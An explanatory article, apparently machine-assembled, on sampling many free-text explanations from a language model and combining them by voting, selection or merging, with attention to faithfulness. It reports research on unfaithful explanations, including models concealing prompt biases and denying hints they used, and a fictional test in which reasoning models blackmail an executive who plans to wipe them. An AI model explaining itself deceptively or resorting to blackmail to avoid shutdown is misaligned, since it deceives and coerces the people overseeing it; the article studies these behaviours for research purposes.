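# Combining many sampled free-text explanations from a language model

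## What a sampled explanation is, and what makes it good

A free-text explanation is a language model's statement, in ordinary language, of why it gave an answer. People read these explanations to decide whether to trust an answer, to trace an error, or to judge whether a case needs a second look. But a model rarely writes the same explanation twice, so someone who asks it the same question ten times may get ten different explanations of the same answer, with no indication of which to keep. One approach is to sample many explanations independently and reduce them to one, either by returning one of them unchanged (selection) or by writing a new explanation from their contents (merging).

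### One question, three explanations

Take a question from ARC-Easy, a collection of grade-school science questions in multiple-choice form. Someone opens a bottle of strong perfume at the front of a classroom, and the smell gradually spreads through the room. Which process explains this: (A) osmosis, (B) diffusion, (C) cell activity or (D) cell transport? The answer is B. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, put this question to Mistral-7B, a small openly available model, and printed five texts that it produced from one and the same prompt. Three of them run roughly as follows:

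- Perfume molecules are most concentrated near the bottle and spread to other parts of the room. Diffusion is movement from higher to lower concentration, so the answer is B.
- Molecules move at random. Many start near the bottle and few elsewhere, so the random motion produces a net flow outward. That is diffusion, answer B.
- Cell activity and cell transport involve cells, and osmosis involves water crossing a membrane. None of these fits perfume in air. Diffusion does, so the answer is B.

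A science teacher would accept any of these, but they differ in more than wording. One applies a definition, another gives a mechanism, and the last works by elimination. The full texts overlap more than the condensed versions do. All five mention the difference in concentration and dismiss the other options, but only two mention random motion. A combining procedure has to make decisions such as whether to include random motion in the single final explanation.

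### How one prompt yields different texts

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each word piece is, enters at this conversion. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) gives the usual formula. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability of that token is

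$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose that only three tokens could open the explanation of the perfume answer, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 77.1% | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

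In practice, a temperature of zero means always taking the most likely token, which in principle produces the same text on every run. At any higher temperature, the program draws each token at random according to the probabilities. In this example, one opening is strongly favoured at a temperature of 0.7, with a probability of 0.771, but five independent samples would all start with it only about 27% of the time (0.771 to the fifth power).

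Small differences at the start then grow, because each new token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one. One of the Mistral texts opens with a plan to eliminate the alternatives, and an argument by elimination most naturally follows. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the two common ways to do this. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds p. Proskurina and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 with no such cutoff.

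In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) partly separate variation in wording from variation in the reasons themselves. They asked models to make a decision and rank the three factors that most influenced it, then gave the models the same input again. When the models named the factors in their own words, 93% of the positions in the ranking changed on a task of matching clients to financial advisors, and 86% changed on a task of rating the risk of a prompt. When the models had to choose factors from a fixed list, about 24% changed on each task.

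So paraphrase probably explains much of the apparent instability, though perhaps not the whole drop, since a short list also leaves a model fewer factors to name. The remaining quarter reflects real changes in which factor appears in each position, including cases where the same factors only swap places. These figures do not isolate the effect of temperature, because Pawar and colleagues ran their main evaluation at temperature 0 and report no separate setting for this comparison.

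Proskurina and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a raw text predictor to follow requests. The five samples for a question shared more wording after tuning, for all three models and on all three question sets. The study's measure counts overlapping word sequences, so it cannot show whether the reasons also became more alike.

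### Explanations written before and after the answer

The perfume texts came from a prompt that ended with "Let's think step by step", and each text gives its answer in the last sentence. They are chains of thought, meaning reasoning text that a model generates before its answer and that the answer then depends on. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They placed a few worked examples in the prompt and found that this improved performance on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. More recent "reasoning models" routinely produce such text. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes them as showing the user their reasoning as well as the final answer.

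A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer. The model first returns B, and somebody then asks why. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as formulas. Let $x$ be the question, $\hat{y}$ the answer, $z$ a post-hoc explanation and $r$ a chain of thought, and read the sign $\sim$ as "drawn from". For a post-hoc explanation,

$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

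and for a chain of thought,

$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, r)$$

In the first pair the explanation depends on the answer, and in the second the dependence is reversed. In practice, the difference can be just the order of the parts of the reply. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which compares several types of explanation, obtains its chains with a prompt that tells the model to reason before answering and to fill in a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field. Because the model writes from left to right, it has already written the reasoning when it produces the answer.

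The order of explanation and answer matters when drawing many samples. Five chains of thought can end in different answers because each sample produces its own, while five post-hoc explanations of B all explain the same answer. The five Mistral chains agree because this question is easy, and on a harder one some of them would probably have reached a different answer.

A chain of thought may not be the true account of how the answer came about, even though it comes between the question and the answer. In the formula, the answer depends on the question $x$ as well as on the chain, so something in the question may determine the answer whatever the chain contains. Sun notes that a coherent chain may still rationalise an answer rather than reflect what influenced it.

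### Faithfulness and plausibility

All three perfume explanations give good reasons why B is correct, but they don't establish why Mistral-7B returned B. The model might have returned it because phrases about spreading smells often appear near the word "diffusion" in its training text. In that case, the physics in the explanation would be true but would have had little to do with the answer. Oana-Maria Camburu, whom Ambsdorf (2022) quotes in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation describes the model's decision-making, and says it should not be confused with a sound argument for solving the task.

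*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, which for a free-text explanation means how accurately it reports what produced the answer. An explanation can have either property without the other.

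Turpin, Michael and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), give a clear example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. They asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after showing them worked examples. In one version of the prompt, they reordered the options so that the correct answer in every example was (A). One question asked whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible.

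With the ordinary examples, Claude 1.0 reasoned that Rooney is a soccer player and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and it correctly concluded that the sentence is plausible. With the reordered examples, it wrote that the phrase is not common in soccer and that "eighteen" likely refers to a yard line in American football or golf, and it concluded that the sentence is implausible, which was option (A). A reader who knows little about soccer could well find this explanation convincing, but it does not mention the reordering, which was the only change between the two prompts. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

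Newer models have the same problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarises later work on reasoning models, including cases in which a model wrote that it had seen no hint in the question, although it had demonstrably used one.

An explanation can also be faithful without being convincing. Suppose a prompt contains ten worked examples whose answer is always B, followed by the perfume question, and the model answers B because of the pattern. The explanation "I answered B because the earlier answers were all B" would be faithful, but hardly anyone would accept it as a reason for choosing diffusion.

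Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. People cannot see whether an explanation matches what happened inside the model, and if they could, they would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions does not establish this match either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words over the highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights would not show how the model works. Sun treats this practical benefit as a separate quality, utility.

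Picking the most convincing of five sampled explanations selects for plausibility. Showing that it also improves faithfulness requires separate evidence, which researchers usually seek by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes too. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is always a simplification, so they propose asking how faithful it is, for which model and on what kind of input.

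### Answer voting

The idea of sampling many times and combining the results became popular as a way to get better answers, with no thought of better explanations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed the procedure, which here goes by the name of answer voting:

1. Prompt the model to reason before it answers.
2. Sample several chains of thought at a temperature above zero.
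3. Extract the final answer from each chain, for instance by reading off whatever follows the words "The answer is".
4. Count the answers and return the most frequent one.

If the model produces $m$ chains with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the returned answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 if chain $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for $a$. If five chains for the perfume question ended in B, B, A, B and D, then B would have three votes, A and D would have one each, and the procedure would return B. The five chains that Mistral-7B actually produced all ended in the same answer.

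The method relies on the idea that several correct lines of reasoning usually lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a 60-mile bike trip on which Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The model has to find the distance between the stops. Its most likely chain of reasoning subtracts 20 from 60 and gives 40. One sampled chain subtracts both 20 and 15 from 60, and another places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20. Both give the correct answer, 25.

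Answer voting with 40 chains per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of that period, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Weighting each chain by its length-adjusted probability gave 74.1%, so counting every chain equally worked just as well.

Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often. If a question has two possible answers and a single chain is right 60% of the time, a vote over five independent chains is right about 68% of the time. If a single chain is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only about 32% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studies the second case on hard science questions, where more samples reinforce the wrong answer.

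There is also evidence that agreement between samples is a weaker sign of correctness in models that reason at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off and found that, in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers matched more often with it on. The gains from combining samples have also shrunk. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that on modern models accuracy levels off after a few samples and sometimes falls with many.

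When the goal is an explanation, the more basic limitation of answer voting is that it does not return one. It counts the answer each chain reaches and discards the chains, which Wang and colleagues describe as optional and used only to reach the answer. If B wins by three votes to two, three chains support B, and the count gives no reason to prefer any of them.

Applying the same formula to the texts does not help either. The five Mistral chains are all different strings, so each would get one vote and they would tie. Voting on answers cannot help choose between post-hoc explanations, because every sample explains the same answer. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers and suggest it could extend to open text given a good measure of whether two texts agree. A method for explanations therefore also needs a way to compare the texts and then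 choose one or write a new one.

Winning the vote also doesn't show that the reasoning is correct. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question is whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US city called Albany. One sampled chain correctly answers no, but relies on two population figures that, as they point out, are not exactly right. The chain's vote still counts in full despite the errors in its explanation.

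### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

Wang and colleagues called their method self-consistency, and later papers such as *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) still use the term in this sense. Others, including Parcalabescu and Frank in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), use it for a property, agreement between a model's own statements and its behaviour. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing faithfulness tests actually measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. In their view, this consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce matching answers and explanations through unrelated internal processes.

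The method can produce a unanimous vote on a question even when the model lacks the property. Suppose that all five chains for the perfume question end in B and cite the difference in concentration. Someone then rewrites the question so that the perfume is evenly spread through the room from the start, and the model still answers B for the same stated reason. Its statement about what mattered does not fit its behaviour. From here on, "answer voting" means the method, and "self-consistency" means only the property.

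## Deciding what to explain and drawing the samples

The first step in combining explanations is to decide what the final text should explain. The text could explain one answer the model has already given, the answer that won a vote over several chains of thought, or the model's whole spread of answers to the same input. Each calls for a different way of drawing the samples.

Suppose a company uses a language model to decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job. If the company runs the model once and it answers yes, a manager may want the reason for that answer. If the company samples 20 chains and goes with the majority, the manager needs to know why most of the chains reached the same answer. An auditor may want to know how often the model would answer yes to the same résumé, and on what grounds.

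### Explaining one answer already given

To explain a single answer, one can hold it fixed and sample explanations after it. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) does this with two prompts. The first asks a multiple-choice question and requests only the answer. The second repeats the question, states the model's choice, and asks for an explanation, ideally in two short sentences. Repeating the second prompt gives many post-hoc explanations of the same answer.

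The weakness is that the model reads its own answer as text in a prompt, and would probably also justify an option it never chose if someone substituted that option. Drawing more samples therefore gives a wider range of justifications, but doesn't help identify which of them, if any, is faithful.

The method suits answers that the model gave without reasoning first. If the model wrote a chain of thought before answering, that chain may have shaped the answer. Newly sampled chains that reach the same answer show how the model tends to get there, but they played no part in producing the original answer.

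### Explaining an answer that won a vote

A voted answer requires joint sampling, in which each draw contains both a chain and the answer it leads to. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe this formally. They split every completed output into a reasoning trace $r$ and an answer $a$. Voting then estimates the total probability of each answer, added up over all the traces that could lead to it:

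$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r, a \mid x)$$

The sum discards the differences between traces, so Hariri and colleagues separate choosing the answer from choosing which reasoning to display. *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (2025) also samples answers together with their explanations, to measure how much the reasoning varies.

Suppose that the 20 chains about the job applicant come out as follows, with A for an interview and B for a rejection:

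| Answer | Main reason in the chain | Number of chains |
|---|---|---|
| A | The applicant has run a help desk | 5 |
| A | The applicant holds a relevant certificate | 4 |
| A | The applicant has been promoted steadily | 3 |
| B | The applicant is overqualified | 8 |

A wins by 12 votes to 8, but no single chain explains why, because the model wrote each one without seeing the others. A would still win by 11 to 8 if any one of its 12 chains were removed. The most common reason for A appears in only five chains, fewer than the eight that favour B. Without those five, A would lose by 7 to 8, and without the four chains about the certificate there would be a tie. A wins because three separate reasons led to the same answer.

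Showing the manager one of the help-desk chains would therefore give a reason that a quarter of the chains relied on. A text that combined all three grounds for an interview would present an argument that no chain made. An accurate explanation of the vote has to report the counts, including the eight chains for B.

### Explaining the spread of answers

The losing answers matter as much to the auditor as the winning one. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, study texts that summarise everything a model might answer. In their example, a model asked for the main city of France would usually name only Paris, whereas a summary of its possible answers might report 75% confidence in Paris and mention Toulouse and Marseille as alternatives.

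They define an ideal summary with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $A_1, \dots, A_N$ be the sampled answers, $S$ the summary and $B$ a further answer from the same model. The summary is ideal if it is as informative about the next answer as the samples themselves:

$$\mathcal{I}(A_{1:N}; B) = \mathcal{I}(S; B)$$

To test this, they drew a new answer, hid one of its words and had a second model predict the hidden word, once from the summary and once from the samples. The closer the two predictions, the better the summary. They tried 16 models on questions from three collections. A summary of 20 sampled answers scored better than the model's single most likely answer for 15 of the models and equally well for the smallest. For Qwen2.5 72B, the difference between predictions was 0.091 with the single most likely answer and 0.084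 with the summary. It was 0.094 when that model listed the possible answers without sampling, and 0.096 when it was allowed to reason first.

The gain looks modest partly because the single answer was already the right summary on half of the questions, where Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time. The model also described its own uncertainty poorly. On 36% of all questions, it reasoned about the options and then named several possible answers, although the samples contained only one.

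Kirchhof and colleagues summarise answers, and their score does not measure whether the reasons given for those answers are faithful. But the same sampling would also help explain why the answers vary. The auditor could sample each answer together with its chain of reasoning and keep both sides, with 12 of 20 answers for an interview on three grounds and 8 against it because the candidate is overqualified.

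### Finding out which reasons made a difference

The counts in the table show how often each reason appeared but not how much it influenced the answer. If the help desk had not come up, some of those five chains might have reached A through the certificate instead. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this problem in *Thought Branches*. They argue that a single chain is not enough to support claims about what caused an answer, because a reasoning model can produce many different chains from the same prompt.

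Their method regenerates part of a chain many times:

1. Choose a sentence in the chain and keep everything before it.
2. Let the model write a new continuation from that point, and repeat this 100 times.
3. Keep the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original one.
4. Compare their outcomes with the outcomes when the original sentence is present.

If $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ its replacement, and $A'$ and $A$ the outcomes without and with the original, then the importance of the sentence is

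$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \;\|\; p(A)\,\right]$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they are identical. Models often return to an idea later in the chain after it is removed, so Macar and colleagues also resample any later sentence that brings it back, until it stops returning. The original sentence's resilience is the number of interventions this takes. They then recompute the importance using only chains where the idea is absent.

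Macar and colleagues applied the method to a fictional scenario in which a model managing company email learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail. Some of these chains contain sentences about the model's own survival, but removing those sentences barely changed the outcome, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. These sentences also disappeared after about one to four interventions, the fewest of any category. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. An explanation that gave survival as the motive would have been plausible but probably wrong, although Macar and colleagues caution that their method cannot show what happens inside the model.

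The effect of editing a chain of thought also depends on where the new sentences come from. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced on resampling had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail altogether. Tests that edit a chain by hand can therefore underestimate how much its content affects the model's behavior.

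Resampling can even reveal an influence that no chain mentions. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, changing only the name on each résumé and drawing 500 chains for every version. Models almost never cite ethnicity or gender in such chains, but sentences that raised the chance of an interview appeared somewhat more often when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a white man (a correlation of 0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted on average for 77.5% of the name's total effect, though the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Finding this required comparing many chains from two versions of the input, because combining chains from one version alone would have produced a text about qualifications.

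The method's main drawback is the amount of sampling it requires. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 50 sentences needs 5,000 partial chains, so the method currently suits research more than everyday explanations.

### How many samples to draw

A 12 to 8 vote for A over B is weaker evidence than it may look. If the model were evenly split between them, 20 chains would still give A at least 12 votes about a quarter of the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, derive a rough threshold for telling a real lead from chance. With $N$ samples, the shares of the two leading answers should differ by at least $1.16/\sqrt{N}$. For 20 chains this is 0.26, but A leads by only 0.20. A lead of that size would need 34 chains to meet the threshold. The threshold is lenient when there are only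 two options, because the formula treats the two shares as independent, when in fact every vote for A is one fewer for B.

Most research on how many samples to draw concerns the accuracy of the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the traditional rule that accuracy rises with more samples but improves little after about 40. Results on newer models are less favourable. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, when the number of samples went from one to 20. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at around 10 samples and declined slightly after 15. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which cost about 15 times as much as one.

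These experiments are small. The Flash-Lite tests used 250 questions, so a gain of 0.4 points is one question. A second model chose the final answer from the chains, so some of the decline may come from its mistakes rather than from the extra samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most two points on MATH-500, so an improvement of 1.6 points removed most of its remaining errors. The results support a narrower conclusion, that extra samples add little where one chain is nearly always right.

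Accuracy alone is not enough to decide how many explanations to draw. Three chains may be enough to show which answer leads, while the next 10 still bring up new reasons. If all the samples explain one fixed answer, drawing more cannot change its accuracy. A reason that appears in one explanation out of ten has a 41% chance of appearing in a set of five samples, 65% in a set of 10 and 88% in a set of 20. The number needed also depends on how the explanations are combined. A procedure that keeps only claims found in more than a certain share of explanations has to estimate that share for each claim, and with five samples the estimate can move only in steps of 20 percentage points.

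There is little direct evidence on how many explanations to sample. Wang and Atanasova chose 20 after a small comparison of sample counts. Kirchhof and colleagues found that going from 10 to 20 samples changed the score by at most 0.002 for 15 of the 16 models, but they tested summaries of answers rather than explanations.

Stopping early can greatly reduce the number of samples needed for voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* reports that Adaptive-Consistency, which stops once the answers converge, needs up to 7.9 times fewer samples and loses less than 0.1% in accuracy. Another method, RASC, also scores the quality of each chain and uses about 70% fewer samples. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes a third, the Martingale Majority Certificate, which uses statistical bounds to decide when the leading answer is secure.

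For explanations, these rules may stop too soon. If the first five chains all favour an interview, a rule based on answers could stop sampling before most of the reasons have appeared. If the answer is fixed in advance, such a rule is no use, because every sample agrees from the start. A rule for explanations would have to track whether new samples still add new claims. Early stopping also complicates research, because two combining methods may work from different numbers of samples. Hariri and colleagues recommend comparing such methods on the same fixed set of samples.

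### Choosing the temperature

Raising the temperature varies the wording, and Li and colleagues found that it also changes which answers the model gives most often. On two sets of mathematics problems, single chains became less accurate as the temperature rose, but the vote over many chains became more accurate, often peaking near a temperature of 1.0. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower. Answers vary more at high temperatures, so it takes more chains to identify the most common one. Low temperatures need fewer chains but can amplify a bias towards a wrong answer.

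Li and colleagues propose adjusting the temperature during sampling. Their procedure starts with five chains, then lowers the temperature if the two leading answers are close and raises it if one is well ahead. The gains are modest. For Qwen2.5-7B with 40 chains on MATH, accuracy averaged over different starting temperatures rose from 51.8% to 53.2%, and accuracy at the best starting temperature rose from 54.9% to 55.1%.

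The right temperature for sampling explanations again depends on the target. When the answer stays fixed, a higher temperature can bring out reasons that the model rarely gives, and Wang and Atanasova used 1.0 for this step. In joint sampling, a higher temperature also changes the votes. An answer that the model gives 60% of the time at one temperature may have a different share at another, so an explanation that includes a 12 to 8 split should also include the temperature.

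### Why independent samples share the same bias

Independently drawn samples don't influence one another, but they can still share the same errors. They all come from the same model and the same input, so whatever pushes the model towards a wrong answer or a misleading reason affects every sample.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how large the shared part can be. They asked 15 openly available models to estimate quantities that are hard to know exactly, and collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. They divided each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, and a random remainder. When $N$ independent answers are averaged, the expected squared error is

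$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{N}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $A$ is the variance of its average error from question to question, and $B$ is the variance between answers to the same question. More samples reduce only the last term.

In the typical model, the shared part made up about 91% of the variance in error. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and combining them reduced the error by only 1.7%. The random remainders of different answers were practically uncorrelated, so the sampling itself worked as intended. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, combining them would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.8 or 1.0 changed the combined error by at most about 1%.

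Voting has the same limit. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, a vote over 64 chains was less likely to be right than a single chain on 56.6% of hard science questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because it rose a lot on a minority of questions. Even on the questions where Llama's chains agreed most, the most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

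These experiments measured answers, but the same reasoning applies to explanations. Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's examples so that the correct one was always A. All the chains sampled from that prompt would be subject to the same bias towards A. A faithful explanation should report this bias, although it would be an error to remove if the aim were accuracy. If none of the samples mentions it, neither selecting among them nor merging them will add it.

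### Varying the prompt or the model

Changing the prompt is one way to get more varied samples. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) paraphrases the question several times and collects an explanation for each version. Researchers disagree about how much variety models can produce. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models repeat themselves, and each other, even on open-ended questions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that this comparison was too easy because it set responses to one prompt against responses to unrelated prompts. They also find that changing the prompt reliably increases measured diversity.

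However, more varied texts may not contain more varied reasons. Paraphrasing the question also changes the model's input, and may change its answer. Paraphrases are useful for checking whether the model still gives a reason when the wording changes slightly. But if the goal is to explain one answer to one particular question, an explanation sampled from a paraphrase explains the answer to a slightly different question.

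Sampling from several models is even less suited to explaining one model's decision. Another model may produce a good argument for interviewing the applicant, but it did not make the decision, so its argument cannot be a report of why the first model answered yes. Mixing models makes more sense when the aim is to find the best case for an answer or to explain a vote among all of them.

Even then, different models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote over 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%.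 Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with sampling each model separately, but no mixture beat the most accurate model on its own.

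## Selecting one explanation from the samples

Selection returns one of the sampled explanations word for word, so the reader gets text the model actually wrote, as coherent as any single sample. However, it discards any reason found only in the other samples. Selection rules use very different criteria, such as similarity to the other samples or approval by a judge.

### Choosing the answer before the explanation

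When the samples are chains of thought that reach different answers, choosing the best-looking text can change the answer. In the example of the job applicant, 12 of 20 chains recommended an interview and eight recommended rejection. If the best-written chain is one of those eight, a rule that considers only the quality of the texts returns the answer that lost the vote. Hariri and colleagues prevent this by separating the two decisions:

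1. Count the answers and return the most frequent one.
2. Score the rationales of the chains that end in this answer, and show the one with the highest score.

Let $Y_i$ be the full text of sample $i$, $a_i$ its answer and $\hat{q}_N(a \mid x)$ the share of the $N$ samples that give answer $a$. With $\tilde{T}$ for the score, the rule is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \hat{q}_N(a \mid x), \qquad i^{\star} = \arg\max_{i:\, a_i = \hat{a}} \tilde{T}(x, Y_i)$$

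The eight chains for rejection count in the vote, but none of them can be chosen as the explanation. To be complete, the rule also needs a way to break ties and something to return if no sample contains a usable answer. When the explanations are post-hoc and the answer is fixed, only the scoring step is needed.

Hariri and colleagues do not specify what the score measures. It could measure the quality of a chain's argument, or how typical the chain is of the 12 that favour an interview. Either way, one chain must represent all 12, although there are three different reasons among them.

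### Centroid selection

One way to find a typical explanation is to compare the explanations' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in space, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar the texts are. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

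Wang and Atanasova applied this idea to post-hoc explanations:

1. Sample 20 explanations of the same answer.
2. Compute an embedding of each with SentenceBERT, a model built for comparing sentences.
3. Average the 20 embeddings. The result is the centroid.
4. Return the explanation whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the centroid.

They included the rule as a baseline for refinement, and it lowered the unfaithfulness rate a little compared with a single explanation.

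The centroid is a shortcut for comparing every explanation with every other. Suppose that each embedding $e_i$ has length 1, so that the cosine of two embeddings is simply their dot product. The centroid is $c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j e_j$, and therefore

$$\cos(e_i, c) = \frac{e_i \cdot c}{\|c\|} = \frac{1}{\|c\|} \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} e_i \cdot e_j \right)$$

The expression in brackets is the average similarity of explanation $i$ to all the samples, including itself. The self-similarity adds $1/N$ to every average, and the length of the centroid, $\|c\|$, is the same for every explanation, so neither affects the ranking. The explanation nearest the centroid therefore has the highest average similarity to the others. If the embeddings have different lengths, longer ones have more weight in the centroid, and the two rules can select different explanations.

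Choosing the sample with the highest average similarity is a case of minimum-Bayes-risk selection, a method that researchers have used widely in machine translation. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives the general form. For a set $Y$ of $N$ samples,

$$y_{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \in Y} U(y, y')$$

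The utility $U(y, y')$ measures how good $y$ would be if $y'$ were the right text, and in practice it is often the similarity between the two. Since the right text is unknown, the rule treats each sample in turn as the right text and returns the sample with the highest average utility.

Hariri and colleagues show that answer voting is the same rule with a utility of 1 when two answers match and 0 when they differ. Centroid selection replaces this all-or-nothing match with a graded one. This solves the problem with the five perfume explanations, which would each get one vote under answer voting because no two are identical.

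For 20 explanations, the shortcut also reduces the number of comparisons from 190 to 20, because it compares each explanation with the centroid instead of with every other explanation. *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (2024) uses an averaged embedding in the same way. *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) notes that this averaging assumes an approximately linear scoring function. A dot product is exactly linear, so when the embeddings have length 1, the shortcut selects the same explanation as comparing every pair.

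Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove that, under certain assumptions, the method approaches the highest possible expected utility at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of samples used for comparison, so halving the remaining gap takes four times as many samples. If the utility is similarity, the method approaches the most typical explanation, which can still be unfaithful.

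### When the most typical explanation is vague

An invented example with five explanations shows how the rule can go wrong. Their embeddings have length 1 and lie in a plane, at the angles in this table:

| Angle | Explanation for the interview | Average similarity to all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | The applicant has run a help desk | 0.573 |
| 10° | The applicant has managed user support | 0.664 |
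| 45° | The applicant's background suits the role | 0.811 |
| 80° | The applicant holds a networking certificate | 0.664 |
| 90° | The applicant is certified in network security | 0.573 |

The centroid points to 45 degrees, so the rule returns the statement that the applicant's background suits the role. This is the only one of the five explanations that doesn't give a specific reason. The rule selects it because it is moderately similar to all the others, whereas each specific explanation closely resembles one other specific explanation and has little in common with the remaining two.

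More samples correct this only slowly. Suppose the model generates three more explanations about user support, all at 5 degrees. Explanations about support now outnumber those about certificates five to two, but the centroid has moved only to 28 degrees, which is still closer to 45 than to 10. A fourth moves it to 25 degrees, and the rule then returns the explanation at 10 degrees.

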